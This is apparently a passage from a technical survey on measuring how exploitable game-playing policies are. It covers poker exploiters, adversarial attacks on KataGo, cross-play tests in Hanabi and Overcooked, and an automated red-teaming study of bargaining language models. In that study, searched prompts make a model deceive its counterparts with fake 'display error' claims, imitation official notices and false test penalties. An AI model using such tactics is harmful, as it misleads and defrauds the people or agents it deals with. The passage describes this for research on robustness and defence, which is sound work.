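Local best response relies on a rule of thumb about poker, so it doesn't carry over to other games. Timbers and colleagues replaced the rule with a neural network that learns to attack a particular policy. They adapted the method of AlphaZero, which mastered Go and chess by self-play. Before each move, their attacker searches through many continuations, spending more time on those that look promising. The network guides this search by suggesting moves and estimating who will win. After each game, they train the network to predict the outcome and the moves that the search preferred, which improves later searches.

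In games with hidden information, the attacker must search without knowing the opponent's real cards. It uses the frozen policy to work out how likely each hidden hand is, as in local best response, and samples hands with those probabilities. If it searched using the real cards, it could win more than any legitimate player, and its winnings would no longer be a lower bound on exploitability.

Timbers and colleagues first tested the attacker in games where they could calculate the exact NashConv. Against a random player in Leduc, a version that stored its estimates in a table found 99.6% of the exact value, while a version with a neural network found 86%. Against a policy trained by a standard reinforcement learning method, the network version found 93% in Leduc and 97% in Liar's Dice. The trained policy was slightly more exploitable than random play in both games.

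They then compared the learned attacker with local best response on simple policies for Texas hold'em. The figures are losses in big blinds, summed over both seats, so always folding scores 1.50 rather than the per-seat average of 0.75.

| Frozen policy | Exact NashConv | Learned attacker | Local best response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always fold | 1.50 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| Always call | 2.33 | 1.61 | 2.31 |
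| Random | 8.80 | 8.71 | 5.69 |

Timbers and colleagues are inconsistent about whether this was limit or no-limit poker. The low figure for always calling suggests it was limit, where the rules fix the size of each bet. In no-limit, always calling can lose 50 big blinds a hand.

Local best response did well against always calling because its assumption about later play happened to be exactly right. Against random play, it missed about a third of the possible winnings because capturing them requires planning several actions ahead. Neither attacker is better overall, so a tester who uses only one can get a badly misleading ranking. With only the learned attacker, always calling would look barely worse than always folding, although its exact NashConv is more than 50% higher.

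In their largest experiments, Timbers and colleagues attacked AlphaZero agents they had trained themselves. In chess, the attacker learned to beat an agent trained on 50,000 batches of games, but not agents trained on 100,000 or more. They think the attacker never won a game against the later agents, and so never received a reward to learn from. These agents were still far from perfect, since even the final one, with search, could beat the ordinary chess program Stockfish only up to level 5.

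In Go, the attacker learned to beat the AlphaZero agent consistently, no matter how much search the agent used, although more search made the agent's weakness harder to find. The attacker avoided passing until the board was almost full. Both players then passed, and the computer's scoring rules gave the attacker the win, even though AlphaZero's network had predicted its own victory with near certainty. Human players would have removed the attacker's dead stones before counting, so AlphaZero would have won.

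This is a real weakness under the rules used in training, but it is an error about how games end and tells us little about how well the agent plays the rest of the game. Timbers and colleagues suggest that the amount of training an attacker needs could be a second measure of strength. Unlike a worst-case score, this would distinguish Schmid's strong chess program from the one that always resigns. Researchers have since attacked much stronger Go programs.

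Short searches can also work in games with more than two players. *Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration* (Anthony, Eccles and colleagues, 2020) uses one for Diplomacy, a seven-player game of shifting alliances, in a version where players can't talk. A turn can have as many as 10⁶⁴ combinations of moves. The method samples some moves for one player and some replies for the others, looks one turn ahead, and uses a neural network to estimate how the rest of the game will go. The researchers used it mainly to improve policies during training. They also developed their own measure of exploitability and found that training reduced it but left the agents "fairly exploitable".

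### Street Fighter and later experiments

Many researchers now train exploiters with general-purpose reinforcement learning, most often PPO, a policy gradient method. *FightLadder* (2024) applied this to the video game *Street Fighter II*. The agents saw only the screen, and both sides played the same character. *FightLadder* trained agents with six methods, froze the best agent from each, and trained a PPO exploiter against each one until the exploiter stopped improving. It used the same exploiter settings throughout and repeated the test with three random seeds.

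The single-player agent trained only against the game's hardest built-in opponent. The other methods train two sides against each other. Independent learning updates both at once, and two-timescale learning makes one side learn much more slowly. Fictitious self-play trains each side against a random selection of the other's past versions, rather than the equilibrium mixture that PSRO uses. League training adds agents trained to find weaknesses in the others, as Ding (2026) explains in *Reinforcement Learning*, a thesis that reprints the same results.

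The study also gave the two-player agents Elo ratings, which estimate relative skill from wins and losses. The two numbers in each cell are for agents that play on the left and right of the screen.

| Training method | Highest Elo rating | Exploiter's success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Single-player PPO | Not rated | 99% / 99% |
| Independent learning | 1082 / 1164 | 96% / 91% |
| Two-timescale learning | 1080 / 919 | 96% / 90% |
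| Fictitious self-play | 1079 / 1150 | 100% / 95% |
| PSRO | 1262 / 1517 | 97% / 88% |
| League training | 1682 / 1503 | 94% / 94% |

The Elo ratings suggest large differences in skill. On the left side, the gap of about 600 points between league training and fictitious self-play corresponds to an expected win rate of 97%. But the exploiters beat both nearly every time, whereas they would have won only about half their games against an equilibrium policy.

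*FightLadder* concludes that two-player methods such as PSRO and league training make policies more robust. The evidence is thin, because most of the differences are a few percentage points and the figures for individual methods vary by up to five points either way. The clearest improvement is PSRO's 88% on the right, compared with 99% for the single-player agent. League training includes exploiters from the start, but a new exploiter could still beat the resulting agents 94% of the time.

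Human players could also beat the agents fairly consistently with simple strategies, including staying in a defensive posture and kicking low at the right moment. The agents had learned some sensible defence, such as blocking when a person attacked, but it wasn't enough to prevent this. The exploiters' success therefore didn't depend on superhuman timing or strange move sequences that only a computer would find.

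*NashPG* used PPO exploiters to compare five training methods in Liar's Dice, Battleship and no-limit Texas hold'em. Each exploiter had the same network design as the policy it attacked and received 10,000 training updates. The paper averaged the results over five seeds and described them as lower bounds on exploitability. The resulting ranking of methods broadly agreed with the head-to-head results, which the paper took as some evidence that the exploiters were informative.

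The agreement is reassuring but not conclusive, because the poker competition shows that policies with similar blind spots may get similar match results whatever their exploitability. The exploiters also had far less training than their targets, which received 250,000 updates. An attacker may need less training, since attacking a fixed policy is easier than learning to play well against a changing one. But without results for longer attacks, it is hard to tell whether a low score means the policy is sound or the exploiter needed more time.

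### Comparing lower bounds

Suppose Anna's policy loses 100 to an exploiter that trained for an hour, and Beth's loses 200 to one that trained for a week. Anna's policy may be safer, or it might have lost 500 to an exploiter that trained for a week. To compare the two policies, testers need to give each attacker the same computing power and training settings, and report how the estimated loss changes during training. If the exploiter is still improving when training stops, the bound will probably rise with more training. A flat curve is better evidence that the bound is close to the worst-case loss, although the chess attacker's curve was flat because it had found nothing to learn from.

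An attacker's compute budget includes the search it does during play. Timbers and colleagues found that the number of continuations their attacker tried before each move had a very large effect in games with hidden information, while most other settings hardly mattered. Their largest attacks used 68 of Google's specialised AI chips for a day. Local best response needed less computation, but a batch of 1,000 hands with 56 bet sizes could still take eight hours, and each published result for the competition programs was an average over 100,000 hands. Local best response's winnings also depended so much on the permitted bets that a figure is almost impossible to interpret without a list of them.

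Luck can affect both the training of an exploiter and the games used to score it. Playing more games reduces only the second source of error. To measure the first, testers have to train several exploiters from different random seeds. The average score shows what a typical attack achieves, but the best exploiter gives the tightest lower bound on worst-case loss. Testers who pick the best exploiter by its score should score it again on new games, since the highest of several noisy scores is likely to be too high.

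Attackers also differ in what they know about the policy. Local best response and the attacker in Timbers and colleagues' poker experiments use the probability that the policy would take each action with every possible hidden hand. A PPO exploiter can learn by playing against the policy, without seeing these probabilities. Some poker programs choose partly at random how to translate a bet, so even their developers can't easily determine the exact probabilities. For these programs, Lisý and Bowling average many samples of the program's strategy to estimate its likely hands, and use a separate sample for its actual move. The attacker then learns nothing that a legitimate opponent couldn't know, so the bound remains valid.

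An attacker with more access to the policy is better at finding its worst case, but less like the opponents the policy will face in ordinary play. In 2015, a team of professionals beat Claudico, a poker program that also relied on a simplified game, by 91 thousandths of a big blind per hand. Local best response later won over 3,000 thousandths per hand from four programs built on the same principle. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the professionals faced a different program and could learn about it only from its play. But they suggest that even strong human opponents may exploit only a small part of a policy's weakness.

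Testers can check an attacker on policies whose exploitability they already know. If it finds 99% of the possible winnings against one policy and 69% against another, they have some idea of how much it might miss elsewhere. These checks are easiest with small games or very simple policies, and an attacker that passes them may still fail against a strong policy in a large game. Exact calculation, where possible, is also much faster. In Leduc, Timbers and colleagues could compute a best response in 30 microseconds, while their learned attacker took 150 seconds to approximate one.

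## Attacking a policy again after it has been defended

After developers train a policy to withstand a known attack, only a new attack can show whether the defence is general or narrow. Testers therefore freeze the defended policy and search for another attack that beats it. If they quickly find a close variant of the old one, the defence was narrow. The most thorough test of this kind so far involves the board game Go.

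### The first attack on KataGo

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid. A player captures a connected group of enemy stones by filling every empty point next to it, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. KataGo was the strongest open-source Go program when researchers attacked it. Like AlphaZero, it learned by self-play and uses a neural network to guide its search. Researchers measure the amount of search in visits, roughly the number of positions the program examines per move. One KataGo network from the end of 2023 needs about 64 visits to play better than any human.

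In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024), the attacker trains against a frozen copy of KataGo and learns only from its own moves. When it searches, it uses KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It starts against a version that does almost no search, and KataGo's search visits increase each time the attacker wins often enough.

In the attack that emerged, the attacker builds a small group of stones, lets KataGo surround it, then surrounds KataGo's ring of stones from the outside and captures the whole ring. KataGo has many chances to save the ring, usually by capturing the small group inside, but its network still predicts a win many moves after the position is lost. According to *Adversarial policies in Go*, the research group's website, an amateur can learn the attack, and it also works against other superhuman Go programs.

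This "cyclic" attacker won 97.3% of its games when KataGo used 4,096 visits, far more than KataGo needs for superhuman play. The attacker still won 72% when KataGo used ten million visits, yet it loses to human amateurs. KataGo is a real counterpart to Schmid's imaginary chess program, which plays superbly except against one line of play.

### Training on positions from the attack

In December 2022, KataGo's developer began using positions based on the cyclic attack to start 0.08% of the program's self-play games. That share grew to a few tenths of a percent as Go players found more such positions. By December 2023, the latest network no longer lost to the original attacker.

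Tseng and colleagues then trained two new attackers against this network. One started from an existing cyclic attacker and found another cyclic attack, which won 65% of games at 4,096 visits and 27% at 65,536. The other started from an early version of the original attacker, saved before it discovered the cyclic attack. It found a different weakness, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and can't recapture because the rules forbid repeating an earlier position. This "gift" attack won 91% of games at 512 visits, but its win rate dropped steeply when KataGo searched more.

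The developer added positions from both attacks to the training in February 2024. By May, the cyclic attacker's win rate at 4,096 visits had fallen from 65% to 3%, and the gift attacker won none of 200 games at 512 visits. Tseng and colleagues then trained another attacker, which used a larger, oblong ring and won 75% of games against the May network at 4,096 visits and 56% at 65,536. A tester who only reran the two earlier attacks would have missed this weakness.

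The larger-ring attack also worked against the December network. At 65,536 visits it won 35% of games, compared with 27% for the cyclic attacker trained specifically against that network. The earlier search had therefore missed a weakness that the December network already had.

### Nine rounds of attack and defence

The positional defence used a small number of examples, mostly from known attacks. Tseng and colleagues' second defence was more systematic. They trained KataGo against the original attacker, trained the attacker to beat the improved KataGo, and repeated this for nine rounds. In each defensive round, KataGo played 18% of its games against the latest attacker and the rest against itself, to preserve its ordinary strength.

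KataGo quickly learned to beat each attacker in more than 95% of games at 256 visits, and it continued to beat attackers from earlier rounds. After the ninth defence, the team trained the attacker again. It then won 59% of games when KataGo used 4,096 visits and 42% when KataGo used 65,536. The attacker was trained with 26% as much compute as the defended network. The paper also reports a 90% win rate for this attacker but doesn't state how many visits KataGo used.

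The final attacker had trained against the intermediate versions of KataGo, so the team also trained two attackers without access to them. The first started from the same early version as the gift attacker and still found a cyclic attack. It won 81% of games at 512 visits but, as *Iterated adversarial training* reports, only 4% at 4,096. The second started from the original cyclic attacker and won 91% and 5% at the same visit counts. The nine rounds had therefore made KataGo harder to beat when it searched deeply, although the final attacker could still beat it.

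All these attackers used the same basic idea but varied the size and position of the ring and the shape of the stones inside it. A person who could stop one could almost certainly stop the rest. KataGo had to learn each variation separately, which is strong evidence that it had learned to recognise particular patterns rather than the general danger to a ring of stones.

The nine rounds also show that a weak attack can make a defence look good. The attackers in rounds five, six and eight did poorly against the networks they trained to beat, so those networks seemed unusually sound. But the final attacker beat every network in the series, even at 4,096 visits. Tseng and colleagues think the earlier attackers had got stuck refining a mediocre attack.

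### A different kind of network

KataGo and its rivals use convolutional networks, which combine information from small neighbouring regions of the board. KataGo's developer suggested that these networks might learn a local rule for judging whether a group is safe, and that the rule might fail on groups that form large rings. Tseng and colleagues tested this by training a Go program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. They estimated that it played at the level of top professionals with 32,768 visits and slightly better than any human with 65,536.

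The original attacker won only 2.5% of games against this program at 512 visits, but after further training against it, the attacker won 78% at 65,536 visits. The type of network is therefore not the main cause of the weakness. Self-play is a likelier cause, because the program meets only opponents that misjudge rings as it does. The transformer also became more vulnerable to the original attack as its ordinary play improved.

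The table gives the results for each defence. The last column compares the attacker's total training compute with the defender's. The attacker's total includes the compute used to train any earlier attacker it started from.

| KataGo network or other defender | Attacker | Defender's visits | Attacker's win rate | Attacker's compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended, June 2022 | Original cyclic | 4,096 / 10 million | 97% / 72% | 10% |
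| Added positions, December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| Added positions, December 2023 | New cyclic | 4,096 / 65,536 | 65% / 27% | 13% |
| More positions, May 2024 | Larger ring | 4,096 / 65,536 | 75% / 56% | 9% |
| Nine rounds | Final attacker in the series | 4,096 / 65,536 | 59% / 42% | 26% |
| Nine rounds | New, from an early version | 512 / 4,096 | 81% / 4% | 5% |
| Nine rounds | New, from the original | 512 / 4,096 | 91% / 5% | 9% |
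| Vision transformer | Original cyclic | 512 | 2.5% | 393% |
| Vision transformer | Retrained cyclic | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

Extra search doesn't explain the attackers' success. Their standard 600 visits were only slightly more than a defender's 512, and when Tseng and colleagues cut the attackers' search to 64 visits, the three that had faced a 512-visit defender still won between 55% and 91% of games.

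### What attack and defence cost

Like Timbers and colleagues, the team proposes to measure robustness by how much training a successful attack needs. For a policy $\pi$ and a target win rate $q$, the measure is

$$C_q(\pi) = \min\{\text{training compute of } \alpha : \alpha \text{ beats } \pi \text{ in at least a fraction } q \text{ of games}\}$$

where the attacker $\alpha$ may use no more computation per move than $\pi$. Every successful attack gives an upper bound on this cost, because a cheaper attack may exist. The cost of winning half the games can never exceed the compute that trained $\pi$, since an attacker could repeat the same training and draw level. The percentages in the table are therefore most informative when they are far below 100%. Those for the vision transformer are high mainly because the team trained it only briefly.

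Over the nine rounds, finding new attacks took 5,114 GPU-days (days of work by one graphics chip), about 18 times the 282 GPU-days needed to train defences against known ones. Tseng and colleagues think that a large enough collection of attacks might eventually produce a sound defence, if researchers can generate them with less computation. They also suggest methods such as PSRO, which train against a varied population and might discover the cyclic attack without help.

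The nine rounds weakened KataGo's ordinary play only slightly. At 4,096 visits, the defended network's Elo rating was 107 points below that of the original, which won 66% of the games between them. The defended network was still clearly superhuman. The networks trained with added positions also continued their normal training and became stronger overall, so their ratings don't measure how much the defence weakened them.

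People could carry out some of the new attacks too. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, studied the attackers' games and then played without computer help. He beat the December 2023 network at 4,096 visits on his third attempt with the larger ring. He needed more than 20 attempts to win at 512 visits with the cyclic attack trained against that network, and he never succeeded with the gift attack at 256 visits or more.

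These results don't settle whether later Go programs have the same weakness. The team did not attack the larger, stronger networks that KataGo began releasing in May 2024. Tseng and colleagues also cite Wu and colleagues (2024) on a network that combines convolutional and transformer layers. It was stronger than a convolutional network of similar size and handled a set of cyclic positions better, but it still misjudged some of them. Those positions came from the original attack, so the experiment did not include an attacker trained against the new network.

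### Language models that bargain

Negotiation gives an attacker more options than Go does, because the attacker can say anything. In *Profit is the Red Team*, Wang, Politi and colleagues (2026) attacked language models in four economic games. In one of these, ultimatum bargaining, two players have up to ten turns to agree on how to divide 100 units. If they reach a deal, each pays a private cost of 30, so their surpluses add up to 40 and an even split leaves each with 20. If they don't, both get zero.

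The opponent was GPT-5.2, a language model from OpenAI, and the attack was a search for better instructions for it. The search generated variants of the opponent's prompt, tried each one in several games against the frozen target, and kept the four that earned the most. It then generated three variants of each of those and repeated the process, for five rounds total. The experimenters gave the search no definition of an attack. After the search, they ran 20 new games with the original opponent and 20 with the best one it had found.

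The search raised the opponent's average surplus against GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, from 20.5 to 65. To earn 65, the opponent must take 95 of the 100 units. The target gets 5 and has a cost of 30, so it ends up 25 worse off than if it had walked away. One successful tactic was to claim that a display error had swapped the two shares, so that an offer of 5 was really an offer of 95. Other successful tactics were to imitate official notices or to tell the target that the test penalised long negotiations.

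Wang and colleagues then tried to make the targets harder to exploit. They collected the games in which a target had lost money, asked the same model to summarise its mistakes as a short list of rules, and added those rules to its prompt. The table shows average surpluses in ultimatum bargaining. In the last column, the target follows its new rules against the same opponent as before.

| Target | Opponent before search | Opponent after search | Target before hardening | Target after hardening |
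|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 20.5 | 65.0 | −25.0 | 7.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 21.0 | 64.5 | −24.5 | 5.0 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 21.5 | 57.9 | −17.9 | 1.6 |
| GLM-4.6 | 22.0 | 55.3 | −15.3 | 4.1 |
| Kimi-K2 | 21.3 | 42.4 | −2.4 | 5.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 20.3 | 39.1 | −13.1 | 9.3 |

For five of the targets, the two middle columns add up to 40, so every game ended in a deal. For GPT-5.2 they add up to 26. If both averages come from the same 20 games, GPT-5.2 made a deal in 13 of them and lost an average of about 20 per deal. The opponent's average of 39.1 therefore understates how exploitable GPT-5.2 was when it accepted an offer.

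The improvement after hardening is large, but an agent that refused every offer would also avoid losses. Refusal alone would account for 25 points of GPT-OSS-120B's 32-point gain, and for more than half the gain of every target except Kimi-K2. The hardened agents' positive averages show that they still made some profitable deals, but not whether they had learned to recognise bad offers or had become suspicious of offers in general.

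A test with fair partners could distinguish these explanations, but Wang and colleagues don't report one. The opponent from before the search would be a convenient partner, since it earned about half the available surplus. GPT-OSS-120B could have earned up to 19.5 against it without hardening. If the hardened version earned much less, the new rules would be making it miss good deals.

The main hardening results also come from rerunning the old attack. Wang and colleagues did repeat the search against hardened targets, but they report the outcome in one sentence, without figures. They call the evidence preliminary and say the targets held up in most settings, while a minority needed more rounds of training. This is more encouraging than the Go results, but it is hard to tell how much the rules generalise without knowing the size of the remaining losses. The search also changed only the opponent's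 prompt, so training the opponent's network might find stronger attacks.

### Testing with an opponent kept out of training

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Loyal Agents*, used a held-out opponent instead. They trained small language models to act for a client without revealing information that the other side could use, such as the client's deadline or highest price. During training, a second language model read each reply and listed the private facts it could infer. A judge then scored how much of each fact had leaked, and the team combined these scores into

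$$L = \frac{\sum_i w_i s_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

where $s_i$ is between 0 and 1 and the weight $w_i$ is 1, 2 or 3 depending on how damaging fact $i$ would be. If a reply fully reveals a fact with weight 3 and hides one with weight 1, then $L$ is 0.75. The reward was the reply's usefulness to the client, also scored from 0 to 1, minus half of $L$.

The agents always trained against Alibaba's Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, which did not itself learn. Huang and colleagues then tested the trained agents against Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, an opponent the agents had never faced.

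| Agent | Opponent | Leakage before training | Leakage after training | Reduction, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B (training) | 57.7% | 14.3% | 43.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | Claude Haiku 4.5 (held out) | 54.1% | 16.6% | 37.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B (training) | 37.0% | 3.7% | 33.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Claude Haiku 4.5 (held out) | 33.5% | 6.0% | 27.5 |

Qwen3-4B kept 86.5% of its reduction in leakage against a held-out opponent, and Llama-3.1-8B kept 82.5%. Part of the shortfall arises because this opponent inferred less from the untrained agents, so there was less leakage to remove.

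The agents did not achieve this by refusing to help. Qwen3-4B's usefulness score rose from 52.5% to 58.8% with the training opponent and to 55.7% with the held-out one. *Loyal Agents* also checked Qwen3-4B during training and found that fewer than 2% of replies protected the client's information by avoiding the task. The bargaining study has no comparable evidence that its agents did more than become cautious.

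### Why a newly trained attacker is a harder test

The held-out test shows that the agents had not simply adapted to one opponent's way of drawing inferences. Claude Haiku 4.5 is a capable model, but nobody optimised it to extract information from these agents, so the test doesn't show how they would fare against an opponent optimised to do so.

Testers can continue to train a held-out opponent against the frozen policy and keep whichever version does best, including the original. The result is still only a lower bound on the policy's worst-case loss, but it is at least as close as the original opponent's and can be much closer. The vision transformer lost 2.5% of games to the original cyclic attacker at 512 visits, but lost 78% to the retrained version even with 128 times as much search.

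A held-out opponent can be dangerous to other policies and still be harmless to the one being tested. The gift attacker won 91% of games against the December 2023 network but none against the undefended 2022 network, even when the 2022 network used only 4 visits. A tester who had picked the gift attacker as the held-out opponent would have found no fault in the 2022 network, which lost 97% of its games to the cyclic attack.

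The weaknesses a new attack finds also depend on where the search starts. Attackers that began from a successful cyclic attack found more cyclic attacks, while the gift attack came from a version of the attacker that had not yet learned a cyclic attack. Starting from the old attack is therefore a good way to test whether a defence covers close variants, but starting elsewhere is more likely to find unrelated weaknesses.

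Held-out opponents are still useful because they require few resources and resemble the unfamiliar opponents an agent will usually meet. For the loyal agents, a harder test would also let the opponent keep asking questions. Huang and colleagues' opponents probe only once, so they never rephrase a question the agent has declined to answer or combine hints from several replies. The team suggests measuring leakage turn by turn over a longer conversation, which would show whether the agent keeps protecting the client's information under repeated questioning.

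## Pairing policies from separate training runs

A policy can also fail with a cooperative partner. If Anna always cooks with Beth, for example, she may rely on Beth to leave clean plates on the left. A new cook who leaves them on the right will slow Anna down, even if he is trying to help. Researchers test for this dependence with cross-play, in which they repeat the same training several times, changing only the random seed, and then pair policies from different runs. The new partner was trained the same way as the old one and is usually about as skilled, so a lower score than with the old partner suggests that the original partners had adapted to each other.

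In 2017, Lanctot and colleagues used an early version of this test, which they called joint policy correlation. They trained pairs of agents in small grid worlds where each agent sees only part of the map. In their laser-tag game, an agent earns a point for hitting the other twice. The agent that gets hit loses no points, so the pair's total is not fixed. On one map, pairs that had trained together earned a total of 30.44 per game, while pairs from separate runs earned 20.03, or 34.2% less. On a larger map, the totals were 20.15 and 5.71.

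There was almost no loss in two other tasks, where the agents collected apples or walked to their destinations. Lanctot and colleagues presume that these tasks don't require coordination, so it hardly matters who the other agent is. A good result in such a task is therefore weak evidence of how a policy would perform with an unfamiliar partner in a task that requires coordination.

They also trained agents with a parallel version of PSRO, which exposes each agent to a mixture of policies instead of a single partner. On the same two maps, the loss fell to 5.5% and 15.0%. The agents earned slightly less with familiar partners than before, but much more with unfamiliar ones.

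### The cross-play matrix

In a two-player task, each training run $i$ produces a policy $\pi_i^1$ for one role and a policy $\pi_i^2$ for the other. The cross-play matrix has a row and a column for each run. Its entry $M_{ij}$ is the average score when the policy for the first role comes from run $i$ and its partner comes from run $j$. With $S$ runs, Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, define the self-play score as the mean of the diagonal and the cross-play score as the mean of everything else:

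$$\text{SP} = \frac{1}{S}\sum_i M_{ii} \qquad \text{XP} = \frac{1}{S(S-1)}\sum_{i \neq j} M_{ij} \qquad \text{gap} = \text{SP} - \text{XP}$$

The percentage losses in laser tag are this gap divided by the self-play score.

*High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs* (Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem with a guessing game. Anna sees a pet, which is equally likely to be a cat or a dog, and Beth tries to guess which it is. Anna can signal by turning a light on or off, which doesn't affect the score, or let Beth see the pet, which loses the pair 3 points. A correct guess earns them 10 points and a wrong one loses 10. Either player can instead end the game on her turn, which earns the pair 1 point.

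Suppose we train three pairs. In runs 1 and 2, "on" comes to mean a cat, and in run 3 it comes to mean a dog.

| | Beth from run 1 | Beth from run 2 | Beth from run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna from run 1 | 10 | 10 | −10 |
| Anna from run 2 | 10 | 10 | −10 |
| Anna from run 3 | −10 | −10 | 10 |

The self-play score is 10, the cross-play score is about −3.3, and the gap is about 13.3. If all three pairs had learned to pay for Beth to see the pet, every entry would be 7 and there would be no gap. A developer who chose by self-play score would pick the light, which scores worse with an unfamiliar partner.

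### Other-Play and Hanabi

The meaning of the light is an arbitrary convention, because either meaning works as long as both players use the same one. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, changed self-play so that training no longer rewards such conventions. They wanted agents to achieve zero-shot coordination, which means cooperating with a partner they have never met when the two sides are allowed to agree beforehand only on the training method.

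Other-Play uses the symmetries of a game, which are ways to relabel it without changing its rules or rewards. In the guessing game, we can swap "on" and "off". During training, the algorithm applies a randomly chosen symmetry $\phi$ to each player's policy, and maximises the average score over these relabellings:

$$J_{\text{OP}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\phi_1, \phi_2}\big[J(\phi_1(\pi^1), \phi_2(\pi^2))\big]$$

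If Anna and Beth rely on the light, the relabelling makes them misunderstand each other half the time, so they average 0. Paying to show the pet earns 7 however the algorithm relabels the light, so they learn to do that instead.

Developers have to know a game's symmetries before they can use Other-Play. In *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021) also showed that several policies can be optimal under Other-Play and still be incompatible with one another. They added a tie-breaking rule that solves the formal problem, but concluded that this problem was the wrong formalization of zero-shot coordination, which is supposed to avoid arbitrary tie-breaking.

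Most of this research has used Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see each other's cards but not their own. They must play the cards of each colour in order and can give only a limited number of hints. The maximum score is 25, although some shuffles make it unreachable. Under the rules in *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (2025), three mistakes end the game with a score of 0.

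In Hanabi, a pair of players can easily turn hints into a private code. One pair might learn that a red hint means "play your newest card", while another learns that it means "discard your oldest". Both codes work in self-play, but a player who reads a hint using the other pair's code will soon make the three mistakes that end the game. Because the colours are interchangeable, Other-Play can shuffle them during training so that a code based on a particular colour stops working.

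*Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Evolving Games* (Hui, Yu and colleagues, 2025) measured cross-play scores in two-player Hanabi of 3.96 for ordinary self-play and 14.94 for Other-Play. Off-Belief Learning (2021) trains an agent to interpret its partner's past moves as if the partner had chosen them at random, so the agent can't rely on a private code. The original version scored 23.76, and a 2022 variant scored 24.30.

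Forkel and colleagues then reached 24.46 with ordinary PPO and no methods designed specifically for coordination. The main change was a larger bonus for randomness during training. After training, they made each policy always choose its most likely action. The table shows their results for one network design, with a bonus of 0.01 and with a higher bonus of 0.05 (0.08 for five players).

| Players | Low bonus, self-play | Low bonus, cross-play | High bonus, self-play | High bonus, cross-play |
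|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 24.51 | 15.45 | 24.48 | 24.45 |
| 3 | 24.76 | 3.57 | 24.48 | 24.28 |
| 4 | 24.59 | 0.31 | 24.34 | 24.10 |
| 5 | 24.09 | 0.32 | 23.32 | 21.27 |

Self-play scores are nearly the same for the two settings, and slightly higher for the worse one. The four-player agents trained with the low bonus score 24.59 with each other and almost nothing with agents from other runs. Rudolph and colleagues found that too small a bonus also made policies more exploitable in zero-sum games, so the same default setting may have misled researchers in both fields.

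Forkel and colleagues proved why the bonus helps in an idealised case, where the policy stores separate probabilities for every situation and training follows the exact gradient. If the bonus is above some threshold, training reaches the same policy from any starting point, and that policy treats interchangeable options alike. However, the policy may be poor. If showing Beth the pet loses 8 points instead of 3, showing it still earns 2 points overall when Beth guesses correctly, which is better than the 1 point for ending the game. But with a bonus above the threshold, Beth guesses too randomly for Anna to rely on her, so Anna learns to end the game.

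### Unfamiliar situations in Overcooked

A gap can have causes other than clashing conventions between the two policies. *OvercookedV2* (Gessler, Ellis and colleagues, 2025) points out that some training runs may have gone badly, or that a policy may fail because its new partner leads it into situations it never saw in training.

They demonstrate the last possibility with a variant of the guessing game. Anna presses one of several buttons, and each button lights one of two bulbs, depending on the pet. Odd-numbered bulbs always mean one animal and even-numbered bulbs the other, so Beth can work out the answer whichever button Anna presses. Ten pairs trained by self-play still failed in cross-play, because each Beth had learned only about the bulbs her own Anna used. A Beth who had trained with an Anna that pressed buttons at random got a perfect score with everyone.

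The team suspected that something similar happens in Overcooked, a popular test in which two simulated cooks make and deliver soup. They trained ten agents in the usual way and ten with a method called state augmentation:

1. Let every pair of agents play together, and save every tenth situation that arises.
2. Continue training each agent with a copy of itself, but start each game from a randomly chosen saved situation.
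3. Repeat this for ten rounds, keeping the total amount of training the same as for the ordinary agents.

Agents from different runs never train together, so they can't agree on a convention, but they do see the situations that other agents create.

| Kitchen | Ordinary, self-play | Ordinary, cross-play | Augmented, self-play | Augmented, cross-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 259 | 255 |
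| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 278 | 277 | 276 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 269 | 198 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 200 | 193 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 184 | 140 |

Gessler and colleagues conclude that cross-play failures in Overcooked come mostly from unfamiliar situations, and that the game is therefore a poor test of coordination. The evidence is strongest in the Forced Coordination layout, where the gap between self-play and cross-play scores almost disappeared. In Coordination Ring, cross-play scores doubled, but self-play scores also rose, so the gap narrowed only from 118 points to 71. Some of the remaining gap could come from clashing conventions.

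They then designed new kitchens that require the cooks to communicate. In the Grounded Coordination kitchens, only one cook can see the recipe, and that cook can take a penalty to show it to the other, as in the guessing game. In Test-Time Protocol, the cooks learn only whether a delivery was correct, and must work out a code while playing. In Demo Cook, the cook who knows the recipe has to show it by putting ingredients in the pot. They also tested fictitious co-play, which trains an agent to play well with a population of self-play agents and their earlier versions. Each cell in the table gives the self-play score followed by the cross-play score.

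| Kitchen | Ordinary self-play | State augmentation | Other-Play | Fictitious co-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounded Coordination, simple | 154 / −55 | 156 / −17 | 122 / 4 | 64 / 46 |
| Grounded Coordination, ring | 164 / −12 | 165 / −16 | 121 / −9 | 86 / 6 |
| Test-Time Protocol, simple | 145 / −81 | 161 / −55 | 121 / −3 | 35 / 6 |
| Demo Cook, simple | 172 / 36 | 170 / 112 | 149 / 47 | 22 / 1 |

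Except in Demo Cook, state augmentation helps much less here, which suggests that the gaps come mainly from private codes. Ordinary self-play agents did use such codes, such as placing a certain ingredient on the middle counter.

### Language models as partners

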